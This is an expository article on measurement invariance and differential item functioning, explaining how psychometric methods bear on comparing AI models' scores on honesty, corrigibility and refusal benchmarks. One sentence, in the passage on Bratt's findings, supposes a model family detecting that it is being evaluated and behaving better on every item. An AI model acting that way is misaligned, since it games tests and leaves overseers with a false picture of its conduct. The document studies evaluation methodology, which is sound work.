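# Measurement invariance and the comparison of alignment properties across AI models

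## What must hold before two models' scores can be compared?

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the property it measures in the same way for everyone who takes it. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of mental tests, where researchers needed it to compare men with women, or pupils in different countries. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers and independent testers compare language models in a similar way, by giving several models the same prompts, scoring the answers and ranking the models by their totals.

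Suppose model A passes 50% of the items in an honesty test and model B passes 45%. Concluding that A is more honest than B assumes that the items measure honesty, that the gap would still be there on a second run, and that two equally honest models would tend to get equal scores. The last assumption is called measurement invariance. Without it, as Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain in a tutorial on comparing groups, a difference in average scores may come from the underlying property or from the way the property turns into scores, and we cannot tell which from the averages alone.

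Some uses of a ranking have weaker requirements. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against giving AI systems tests designed for people, accept that ranking models on a fixed dataset is useful and has driven progress. They object when someone reads the ranking as a measurement of a trait.

### Constructs, items and the latent trait

A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, and it cannot be observed directly. In their 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo treat a construct as a hidden variable that causes a model's responses, so evaluating the model means inferring the construct from those responses.

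For a language model, honesty means not stating what it believes to be false. This differs from truthfulness, which means stating what is true. A model that repeats a wrong date from its training data, and has no better information, is untruthful but not dishonest. To test honesty, a tester therefore needs a stand-in for the model's belief, such as its answer to a neutral version of the same question. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Refusal means declining a request, and tests of it usually check whether a model declines harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

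Other people draw these boundaries differently, which already makes comparison difficult. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as their example. Two tests with "honesty" in their titles may measure different constructs.

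An item is one question, prompt or scenario, together with its scoring rule. For corrigibility, an item might be a simulated task that an operator orders the model to abandon halfway, and the model passes if it stops. A response matrix has a row for each model and a column for each item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, allows a cell to hold a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, or nothing if the model wasn't run on the item. Tests of whether models yield to harmful requests fit this format easily, with attack prompts as the columns, although the "correct" response is often a refusal. When a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, the row describes the model and scaffold together, and a high score may be partly due to the scaffold.

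Most published comparisons reduce each row of the matrix to its average. Psychometricians instead use the row to estimate the latent trait, θ, the number that represents an AI model's position on the construct in a statistical model. The scale of θ is conventional, so zero can mark any reference point, and a higher θ means more of the property.

### Meredith's definition

Write X for the responses to a test and g for the group that a test-taker belongs to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls X measurement invariant with respect to that grouping if

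F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for all values of X, θ and g that can occur. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a response at or below each possible value, and the vertical bar means "given". In words: among test-takers with the same θ, every pattern of answers is equally likely whichever group they come from. Meredith credits the definition to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh and proves that it is equivalent to a statement about independence. Once one knows θ, the group is no further help in predicting the responses.

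For a single item scored pass (X = 1) or fail (X = 0), the condition reduces to P(X = 1 | θ, g) = P(X = 1 | θ). In *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, Wells illustrates this with an instrument that estimates the perimeter of any object. The instrument is invariant if a circle and a rectangle with the same true perimeter get the same reading. If it overestimates rectangles, one must know the object's shape as well as the reading to recover the perimeter. Similarly, a reader would need to know which company built a model to interpret an honesty score that lacks invariance.

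Wells adds that the analogy makes measurement in the social sciences look better than it is, because an engineer can check an instrument against a very accurate tape measure, while no such gold standard exists for mathematical proficiency or depression. There is also none for honesty in a language model.

The definition allows the groups to differ in θ, since comparisons are usually meant to detect that difference. It also defines invariance relative to a particular grouping. Meredith warns that a test that works the same way for men and women may still fail once each sex is split by age. Similarly, an honesty test might work the same way across two developers' models overall, yet work differently for the models from each developer that reason at length before answering.

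The condition covers the whole distribution of responses. Meredith also defines a weaker version that requires only equal averages, variances and covariances at each θ, and he explains why equal averages alone are not enough. If an employer selects applicants by test score, and one group's scores scatter more widely around the same average, equally qualified people have different chances of getting the job. A rule that lets a company release any model scoring above 95% on a refusal test would have the same flaw if one model's scores scattered more widely than another's.

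For language models, the natural group is the model family, meaning the models from one developer or one line of base models, though a single model can also serve as a group. Sühr and colleagues, who restate Meredith's definition for AI, think that one cannot assume invariance between these groups. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions will raise its average score, but it would be odd to say that its general intelligence had also risen. Scores on a refusal benchmark in which most prompts concern weapons could be skewed in the same way if one developer had trained heavily on weapons prompts and another had spread the same effort over many kinds of harm.

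### The two-parameter logistic model

To see what a failure of invariance does to a score, one needs a formula that turns θ into a chance of passing. The two-parameter logistic model, a standard choice in psychometrics, gives it as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The two parameters belong to the item.

Difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a test-taker passes the item half the time. An honesty item with a low b might ask the model an awkward question that it has little reason to dodge. One with a high b might cast the model as a sales agent whose bonus depends on hiding a defect, so that only models with a high θ reliably tell the customer the truth.

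Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the item separates models near its difficulty, b. A model one unit above the difficulty (θ − b = 1) passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. If a = 0, every model passes half the time, because θ drops out of the formula.

The model also assumes local independence, which means that, given θ, the result on one item carries no information about the result on another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the textbook's chapter on these formulas, notes that items sharing a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption. The chapter adds that when every item has the same discrimination, the number of passes contains all the information the responses hold about θ. When discriminations differ, a pass on a sharply discriminating item counts for more, so two models with equal totals can have different estimated traits. Reporting only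 an average therefore implicitly assumes equal discriminations.

Under this formula, invariance means that each item has the same a and b in every group. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, according to which features of the measurement model are the same across groups. When a few of the difficulties differ between groups, the effect can be calculated.

### Equal honesty, unequal scores

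Suppose an honesty test has 20 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Models A and B both have θ = 0, so each should pass any given item with probability σ(0) = 0.5, for an expected score of 50%.

Now suppose five of the items are harder for B, with b = 0.8, for a reason unrelated to honesty. Those five scenarios might depend on reading a long table of accounts that B often misreads, and the scorer marks its honest mistakes as lies. B passes each of the five with probability σ(−0.8) = 0.31, so its expected number of passes is 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.31 = 9.05 out of 20, or 45.25%. A would lead by 4.75 points on a leaderboard, but none of that gap reflects a difference in honesty.

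By contrast, a model C could be slightly less honest than A, with θ = −0.19, while all 20 items work exactly as they do for A.

| Model | θ | Chance of passing each of the 15 ordinary items | Chance of passing each of the 5 accounts items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 45.25% |
| C | −0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45.26% |

Psychometricians use "impact" for a true difference in the trait, such as the one between A and C. The score gap between A and B is measurement bias. Bias on a single item is called differential item functioning (DIF), which means that groups matched on the trait pass the item at different rates. B and C have almost the same expected total, so totals cannot distinguish bias from impact. The response matrix is more informative, because B falls short on five particular items and C falls slightly short on all of them.

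Bias can hide a difference as well as create one. If B were slightly more honest than A, with θ = 0.2, the five accounts items would lower B's expected score to about 50% and the two models would appear to tie. If five other items were harder for A by the same 0.8, both models would score 45.25% at equal θ, and a reader who looked only at totals would not see that half the test was biased.

The response matrix alone does not determine how two models compare. The chance of passing depends on θ and b only through the difference between them, so lowering a model's θ and all its item difficulties by 0.8 changes no predictions. B's row therefore fits two readings equally well. In the first, B has θ = 0 and the five accounts items are unusually hard for it. In the second, B has θ = −0.8, the accounts items are of normal difficulty, and the other fifteen are unusually easy, for instance because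 its developer trained it on similar scenarios. B is as honest as A on the first reading and much less honest on the second. Without a gold standard, an analyst has to choose between the readings by deciding, on other grounds, which items work alike in both models. These anchor items then fix the common scale.

Meredith argues that such a bias probably comes from additional latent variables that are irrelevant to the test-makers' main purpose, such as skill at reading accounts. Bean and colleagues' review of existing benchmarks suggests two likely sources. Structured answer formats, which 21.1% of the benchmarks require, can themselves be hard for a model to produce, and complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. Equal difficulty across models therefore needs to be checked, though none of this proves that any given ranking is wrong. Wu, Li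 and Zumbo, writing about international comparisons of pupils, likewise conclude that nobody should assume a construct is comparable between groups of any kind without evidence.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result each time it is repeated, but a reliable test can still be inaccurate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If the error occurred only with rectangular objects, temperature comparisons between those objects and others would also be consistently wrong.

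More data makes scores more reliable but does not remove bias. In the 20-item example, the standard error of the gap between A and B, on one run with independent items, is nearly 16 points, so a gap of 4.75 points is too small to support any conclusion. If the test grows to 2,000 items, with a quarter of them still harder for B by 0.8, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, but the expected gap remains 4.75. Because that gap is now about three standard errors, an ordinary significance test will most likely show that A scores higher, even though A does not have more of the trait. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Adding them would be a real improvement, but it would not prevent this error.

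The usual analysis of reliability can miss the problem because it treats quirks, such as an item that happens to be easy for one model family, as random deviations that average out over a long test. Quirks that mostly push in one direction do not average out. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a language model judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Because the judge does this consistently, its verdicts are reliable and the analysis does not detect the bias.

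Scores can also be invariant without being reliable. If a = 0 for every item, each model passes half the time whatever its θ. Meredith's equation then holds exactly, because neither the trait nor the group affects the responses, but the scores differ only by chance.

Validity is the broader question of whether the evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparison between populations. Wells classifies evidence of invariance as evidence about a test's internal structure, one of five sources of validity evidence in the American professional standards for testing. The other four are the test's content, how test-takers arrive at their answers, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using the test.

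A test can be invariant and still measure the wrong thing. An "honesty" test made of obscure factual questions, with every false answer counted as a lie, might work the same way for all models and give stable, well-ordered scores, but those scores would rank the models by knowledge. A statistical check of invariance would not catch the mistake, because the θ in such a check is whatever the items have in common, which here is knowledge. If θ were honesty, the test would fail Meredith's condition as soon as two equally honest model families differed in what they knew, but the response matrix contains no direct measurement of honesty with which to check this. The chapter on models describes a similar case, in which developers' web scrapes had picked up the questions from a coding benchmark, so its scores can form an orderly scale of memorisation.

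Evidence that the scores measure the intended construct has to come from outside the response matrix: a defensible definition of the construct, items that cover it, and predictions about how high and low scorers will behave in other settings. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, holds that no purely statistical procedure can supply this evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, describe how often it is missing when claims of general reasoning are based on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions. A claim that one model is more honest than another, based on twenty role-played sales conversations, would have the same weakness even if all twenty worked the same way in both models.

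## How is measurement invariance tested, and what does each level allow?

Meredith's condition covers every pattern of responses at every level of the trait, which is too much to check directly. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model with separate parameters for each group and test, one set of parameters at a time, whether the groups could share the same values. They usually use multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) traces back to a 1971 paper by Jöreskog.

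### The factor model

For one item, the model is

x = τ + λη + ε.

The score on the item is x, and η is the latent trait, written as θ in item response theory. The intercept τ is the expected score at η = 0. The loading λ is how many points the expected score rises when η rises by one unit. The residual ε averages zero and covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a skill that only this item requires. Loadings correspond to discrimination in the two-parameter logistic model, and intercepts correspond to difficulty, except that a higher intercept makes an item easier.

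Suppose an honesty item asks a model to report on its own failed work, and a language model acting as judge rates the report from 0 to 10. The table gives the expected rating for models from two developers, A and B. For B, it shows two separate ways the item could work differently.

| Latent trait η | A's models (τ = 6, λ = 1) | B's models with a lower intercept (τ = 5, λ = 1) | B's models with a smaller loading (τ = 6, λ = 0.5) |
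|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

With the lower intercept, B's models score a point too low at every level of honesty, and so does B's average on this item. With the smaller loading, the error depends on the level of honesty, so B's least honest models score a point too high and its most honest ones a point too low. The two families' averages would still be equal if both were centred on η = 0.

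### From configural to strict invariance

The analyst starts with the configural model, which assigns the same items to the same factors in every group but estimates the numerical parameters separately for each group. An honesty test would fail at this step if its twelve items measured one trait in A's models but two in B's, lying about facts and hiding mistakes. In the published psychological studies of people reanalyzed in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025), the number of factors appeared to differ between groups in nearly half of the comparisons that failed at this step.

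Configural invariance alone does not allow scores to be compared across groups. The latent trait has no natural unit, and a group's average on it cannot be estimated while every intercept is free. With twelve items, the model would have to estimate twelve intercepts and a latent mean from only twelve average scores.

The metric model adds the constraint that loadings are equal across groups. A one-unit increase in η then raises the expected item score by the same number of points in every group, so researchers can compare the trait's relations with other variables across groups. Suppose honesty has a covariance of 0.4 with the computing power used in training, in both families. If an item's loading is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, its covariance with computing power is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, and a reader of the raw scores would wrongly conclude that computing power matters half as much for B.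 Equal loadings remove this error, provided computing power has no separate effect on particular items.

The scalar model adds equal intercepts. B's latent mean is now the only unknown that determines its twelve average scores, so B's average on each item must differ from A's in proportion to that item's loading. If the scores fit that pattern, one can compare group means. The strict model adds equal residual variances, which means that each item's scores scatter equally widely around their expected values in every group.

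Many items have only two or a few possible outcomes. For these, the analyst replaces intercepts with thresholds, the points on an underlying continuous scale at which one answer changes to the next (Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen, 2026, *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*). The sequence of steps stays the same.

Each model is a special case of the one before it, so it cannot fit the data better. The likelihood-ratio test is used to check whether it fits worse by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which follows a chi-square distribution if the added equalities are true. The result depends heavily on sample size. With hundreds of thousands of respondents, the test rejects invariance over trivial differences, and with few test-takers, as in most comparisons of AI models,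 it can miss large ones.

Analysts therefore also look at fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and its best value is 0. By convention, a step passes if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses these limits but notes that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs. Baghaei and colleagues, comparing 32 education systems, allowed RMSEA to rise by up to 0.05 at the metric step, alongside another criterion.

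The last column of the next table shows the results of applying this sequence to a questionnaire about computational thinking, with male and female students as the groups. The results come from *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance*.

| Level | Held equal across groups | Comparison it supports | Result between male and female students |
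|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Factor structure | None | Good fit, CFI 0.977 |
| Metric | Also loadings | Relations between variables | Chi-square up 13.95 for 10 added constraints (p = 0.175), CFI 0.976 |
| Scalar | Also intercepts | Group means | Chi-square up 70.15 for 15 added constraints (p < 0.001), CFI 0.966 |
| Strict | Also residual variances | Individuals, according to Meredith | Significant rise in chi-square, fit indices beyond the cut-offs |

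At the scalar step, the likelihood-ratio test rejected invariance, but CFI fell by exactly 0.01, which is just acceptable. The researchers relied on the fit indices and accepted scalar invariance. An analyst who relied on the likelihood-ratio test would not have compared the two groups' means.

The choice of statistical framework can also change the result. Baghaei and colleagues used both factor analysis and item response theory to test 33 questionnaire scales from an international study of computer literacy. Item response theory indicated invariance for most scales, but factor analysis rejected several at the configural step. A statement that a benchmark passed an invariance test therefore means little without the method and the cut-offs.

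### Comparing individuals

Most applied researchers stop at scalar invariance and don't test strict invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that strict invariance has no direct consequences for comparing group-level quantities such as means. But Meredith concluded that comparing individuals does require it, as Sočan (2026) reports in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*. A leaderboard that lists single models compares individuals, so it needs strict invariance.

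Suppose the company that releases any model scoring above 95 on a refusal test is testing two models from different families, with the same latent trait and the same expected score, 93. If scores scatter around 93 with a standard deviation of 2 in one family and 6 in the other, the first model has a 16% chance of release and the second a 37% chance, even though loadings and intercepts are equal and scalar invariance therefore holds.

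When items are scored pass or fail, as in many AI benchmarks, unequal residual variances can also distort average scores. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that for items with two or more ordered outcomes, scalar invariance makes latent means comparable but may not make average scores comparable, although researchers generally believe it does both. Suppose a model passes an item whenever η + ε is above 0, where the residual ε is normally distributed. At η = 1, the model passes 84% of the time if the residual standard deviation is 1 and 69% of the time if it is 2, even though the threshold and loading are the same. In the two-parameter logistic model, the larger residual variance would appear as a lower discrimination.

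Sočan goes further and argues that scalar invariance is neither sufficient nor, strictly speaking, necessary for comparing individuals. Meredith's condition concerns the scores that a given trait level produces, but someone reading a test result has only the score and wants to know whether two individuals with equal scores have the same expected trait level. When a test is noisy, the best estimate of an individual's trait level lies between the value indicated by the score and the average of the individual's group, so equal scores in groups with different averages lead to different estimates.

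Under scalar invariance, Sočan derives the size of the difference as

Δ = κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C.

Δ is the expected trait of someone in group 2 minus that of someone in group 1 with the same total score. Group 1's average trait is set to 0 and group 2's is κ. The coefficient omega (ω) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait, and C is the score's distance from group 1's average, in units of the trait. If one model family is on average half a standard deviation more honest than another and ω is 0.8 in both, two models with the same score, one from each family, differ in expected honesty by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. At ω = 0.95, the difference shrinks to 0.025.

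This gap remains under strict invariance because the families' averages still differ, but Sočan finds it small in many realistic cases. On a ten-item resilience questionnaire given to people with more and less education, the gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for scores of 12 or lower out of 40. Individuals can be comparable without scalar invariance only through a coincidence among the parameters, which Sočan considers unlikely in real data.

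Meredith and Sočan address different questions. A buyer who wants the best estimate of a model's honesty could reasonably consider the record of the model's family. But a ranking meant to treat equally honest models equally should not lower a model's score because of its family's record, so Meredith's condition is the relevant one for that purpose. Scalar invariance is not enough on either view, and a more reliable test reduces the remaining error.

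### When a step fails

A failure at the configural step usually means the groups need different constructs or the construct needs a better definition. If the metric or scalar step fails, the analyst can look for the items responsible. The standard tool is the modification index, which *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) defines as the expected fall in chi-square when the analyst frees one constrained parameter. The analyst frees the parameter with the largest index, refits the model and repeats until the fit is acceptable.

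Under partial invariance, some items have the same parameters in every group and fix the common scale, while the parameters of the other items differ between groups. According to a common rule, which Leitgöb and colleagues trace to work from 1989 and 1998, two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* applies this rule to compare parents' ratings of their own parenting with their children's ratings, letting all but two intercepts on the autonomy scale differ. It cites a simulation in which inferences stayed unbiased with up to 80% of items non-invariant. But Leitgöb and colleagues also mention studies that found partial invariance insufficient.

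Outside simulations, analysts have to infer which items are invariant, and the inference can be unstable. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examined trust questions asked in the same 12 countries over eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. A few items repeatedly appeared as non-invariant, but much of the list of non-invariant items changed from one round to the next. If an analyst compares more than two model families and frees different items for different families, the comparison of A with B may also rest on a different set of items from the comparison of A with C.

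Approximate invariance relaxes the equality requirement for all items at once. In the Bayesian version, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe, the analyst assumes before seeing the data that differences between groups in a loading or intercept follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. This works well when many small differences cancel out. When a few are large, the assumption pulls their estimates towards the average and distorts the estimates for the invariant items.

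The Asparouhov–Muthén method is designed for cases where a few loadings or intercepts differ greatly between groups. The literature calls it the alignment method, a name unrelated to AI alignment. In the configural model, any choice of latent means and variances fits equally well if the loadings and intercepts adjust to match. The method keeps that fit and chooses the means and variances that leave as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal across groups and only a few clearly different. Gordon, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups*, recommend it because it makes partial invariance easy to handle, whereas item-by-item searches become laborious when there are many groups.

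The 20-item honesty test with five accounts items shows what this choice involves. If A and B are treated as two families and A is placed at θ = 0, B can be anywhere from 0 to −0.8 without changing the fit. A criterion that adds up the square roots of the differences in difficulty, as the Asparouhov–Muthén method does, favours a few large differences, while one that adds up their squares, as a normal distribution does, favours many small ones.

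| B's position | Differences in item difficulty | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items by 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| −0.2 | 15 items by 0.2, 5 items by 0.6 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| −0.8 | 15 items by 0.8 | 13.4 | 9.6 |

B comes out exactly as honest as A using the square roots and slightly less honest using the squares, but both results are wrong if B's true position is −0.8. Leitgöb and colleagues make the same point more generally: the Asparouhov–Muthén method recovers the true values only if they are also the simplest and most invariant description of the data. As a rule of thumb, they expect the method to work when fewer than 20% of the parameters are non-invariant, although it has also succeeded with half of them non-invariant. They add that every method has limits, and that at some point researchers have to accept that invariance does not hold.

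### Is invariance necessary?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), who study people's values across countries, consider the problem overstated. They argue in *Non-invariance?* that a failed invariance test does not show that respondents understood the questions differently, and does not spoil a measure's relations with other variables. Welzel complained in an earlier reply, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that scholars discard useful measures for lack of "internal coherence" even when these are strongly linked to what they should predict.

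On a scale with a fixed top and bottom, a group whose average is close to one end has little room to vary, so its items correlate differently from those of a group in the middle. Welzel and colleagues argue that this is a main source of non-invariance, and their later rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, presents a mathematical proof.

In the two-parameter logistic model with a = 1, the probability of passing, P, rises with θ at a rate of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 where half the models pass and 0.0475 where 95% pass. A linear factor analysis would find a loading about one-fifth as large in the second case, although the item works identically in both. On refusal tests where one family scores near 100%, such an analysis could therefore wrongly indicate that loadings differ between families.

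Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the argument ignores existing factor models for ordered categories. The logistic example supports them, since a model with the right curve would find equal parameters. They also object to judging comparability by correlations with related variables, because these are informative only if the scores are comparable. If the same judge scored both an honesty test and the incident reports used to validate it, and was lenient toward one developer's models, those models would look good on both, and the correlation would seem to confirm the test.

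Bratt's data, from 39 countries and 546,954 respondents, give each side some support. Within each round, countries' simple average scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores from the Asparouhov–Muthén method, so the averages described differences between countries almost as well. Some correlations over time within single countries were lower, such as 0.79 for political trust in Belgium. Bratt does not extend the endorsement to individuals' scores, in which errors cannot average out over thousands of respondents. Repeated runs of a single AI model average out the randomness in its answers but not its own quirks.

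Bratt also shows that a test can miss a serious failure of invariance. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that respondents filled in alone, and reported trust dropped in those countries. Yet the Asparouhov–Muthén method classed 6.9% of the parameters for social trust as non-invariant in that round, fewer than in the round before or after.

In the factor model, if a change lowers every item roughly in proportion to its loading, a lower latent mean accounts for it completely. Similarly, if one family of models detected that it was being evaluated and behaved better on every item, the improvement would appear in the analysis as a higher level of the trait.

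Another critique, *The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), traces the standards for invariance to concerns about fairness when institutions make high-stakes selections of individuals. A talk of the same title argues that cultural constructs need no invariance if they prove valid at the group level. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions whether correlations with outside indices can settle whether scores are comparable. Even if the critics are right about countries, their argument gives little reason to exempt AI leaderboards from these standards, because choosing one model to deploy, or deciding whether to release it, is much closer to selecting an individual than to describing a culture.

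### Scores that presuppose no latent trait

A more radical way to defend rankings is to drop the latent trait and define a score as, for example, the share of 500 listed prompts that a model refused under stated settings. This definition doesn't assume that a hidden trait causes the refusals, so there is no η to hold constant and Meredith's condition doesn't apply. Methodologists call such a measure formative, because the items make up the quantity, and contrast it with a reflective measure, whose items reflect an underlying cause. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up units of beer and wine even if people who drink more of one do not drink more of the other.

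*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on items that each offer two legitimate courses of action representing opposite cultural values. A model's score is the share of its answers on one side. Across twenty models, the rank order remained stable when the researchers changed the role, the topic or other conditions, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The researchers conclude that a score should always be reported with the mix of items that produced it.

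This defence works for claims about the listed behaviour. If A refused 480 of the 500 prompts and B refused 460, then A refused more of them, whatever the reason. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger set, such as a company's own customer requests, ordinary sampling statistics extend the comparison to the whole set. A buyer who cares only about those requests does not need to explain why the models refuse. The counts must still be right, and they will not be if the judge recognises one model's refusals more reliably than the other's.

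The label must also match what was counted. In the example with the accounts items, A leads by 4.75 points because the scorer marks B's honest misreadings as lies. That lead is correct if the label is "answers the scorer marked as lies", but false if the label is "lies".

A definition also doesn't settle how much each kind of behaviour should count. Suppose model A tells the truth in 90% of sales scenarios and 60% of accounting scenarios, and model B in 75% and 80%. A leads by 82.5% to 76.25% on an index with fifteen sales items and five accounting items, but B leads by 78.75% to 67.5% if those numbers are reversed. Both indices are accurate. Units of alcohol can be added because each contains the same amount of ethanol, but there is no similar unit for working out how many concealed accounting errors equal one lie to a customer. Meuleman and colleagues make a related criticism in research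 on values, arguing that Welzel and colleagues adopt the formative view without enough theoretical argument for it.

Saying that A is more honest than B goes beyond the list, because it attributes to A a disposition that should also show in untested situations. One could instead claim only that the index predicts some outcome, such as how often users catch a released model lying. That claim also requires a form of invariance, because equal scores must predict equal outcomes in every model family. Sočan cites a theorem by Millsap that this predictive invariance and measurement invariance can hold together only under restrictive conditions, so evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. To use the index as a forecast, a developer would have to compare scores with later outcomes separately for each family.

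## How do you find a question that favours one group of models?

A failed invariance test shows that a benchmark works differently for two model families, but not which items are responsible. To find them, analysts test each item for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in pass rates between families that remains after matching models on the latent trait. As Cole and Lacey explain in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, DIF is the item response theorists' name for a violation of what factor analysts call invariance.

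Raw pass rates cannot reveal DIF, because the families may differ in the trait itself. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, recommend that we "compare the comparable". Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrates this with a 31-item mathematics test. On item 8, male students led female students by 7.6 percentage points, but among students with similar total scores the difference was not statistically significant. On item 12, female students led by only 3.1 points, yet the matched comparison showed moderate DIF in their favour.

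### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

An item curve plots the chance of passing an item against the latent trait θ. In the two-parameter logistic model, the curve is S-shaped. The item's difficulty determines how far to the right the curve lies, and its discrimination determines how steeply the curve rises. To look for DIF, researchers plot a separate curve for each model family on the same axes. If the item works the same way in both families, the curves coincide.

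Under uniform DIF, the curves have the same shape but one sits to the right of the other, so one family is more likely to pass at every level of the trait. The accounts items in the 20-item honesty test, for example, have a difficulty of 0 for A and 0.8 for B. At any θ, A's odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are 2.2 times B's. The gap in percentage points narrows from 19 at θ = 0 to 5 at θ = 3, where almost every model passes.

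Under non-uniform DIF, the curves differ in steepness. For example, a corrigibility item's order to stop might be clear to A's models but ambiguous to B's, so that B's results depend less on corrigibility. If the item's difficulty is 0 for both families and its discrimination is 1.5 for A and 0.6 for B, A's models pass 82% of the time at θ = 1 and B's pass 65%. At θ = −1, B's models do better, passing 35% of the time compared with 18% for A's. Some textbooks define non-uniform DIF by this reversal. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define it more broadly, as any odds ratio that changes with θ, because the curves may cross at a level that no tested model reaches.

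### Mantel–Haenszel: comparing within ability bands

In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) proposed studying test items with the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which comes from biostatistics. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, counts each group's passes and failures on the item within each band, and combines the bands into one odds ratio.

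For example, one item might come from an honesty test given to 20 models from developer A and 20 from developer B, with half of each developer's models in a low-scoring band and half in a high-scoring band.

| Band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3.50 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.86 |

The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A passes × B fails / n) ÷ Σ(A fails × B passes / n),

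where n is the number of models in the band and the sums run over the bands. Here n is 20 in both bands and cancels, which leaves (42 + 27) / (12 + 7) = 69/19 = 3.63. At similar total scores, the odds of passing are more than three times as high for A's models.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to a scale on which 0 means no DIF:

delta = −2.35 ln α.

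The result is −3.03, and the minus sign means that the item favours A, the reference group. Ignoring the sign, ETS classifies values below 1 as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and 1.5 or more as large. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, translate these cut-offs into pass rates. If the reference group passes half the time, the other group passes about 39% of the time at a delta of −1 and about 35% at −1.5. At −3.03, it passes 22% of the time.

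The significance test gives much weaker evidence. Without DIF, we would expect A's models to account for half of the passes in each band, or 4.5 in the low band and 8 in the high band. They passed 6 and 9 times, a total of 2.5 more than expected. The analyst subtracts 0.5 as a continuity correction, squares the result and divides by the variance, 2.14, to get a chi-square of 1.87 (p = 0.17). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.8 to 16, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for B to a very large one for A.

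*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives ETS's full rule, which combines size with statistical significance. An item counts as negligible if its delta does not differ significantly from zero, and as large only if the delta's absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The next table applies the rule to the same pass rates with more models.

| Models per developer | Delta | Chi-square | p | ETS category |
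|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3.03 | 1.87 | 0.17 | Negligible |
| 40 | −3.03 | 4.85 | 0.03 | Moderate |
| 60 | −3.03 | 7.88 | 0.005 | Large |

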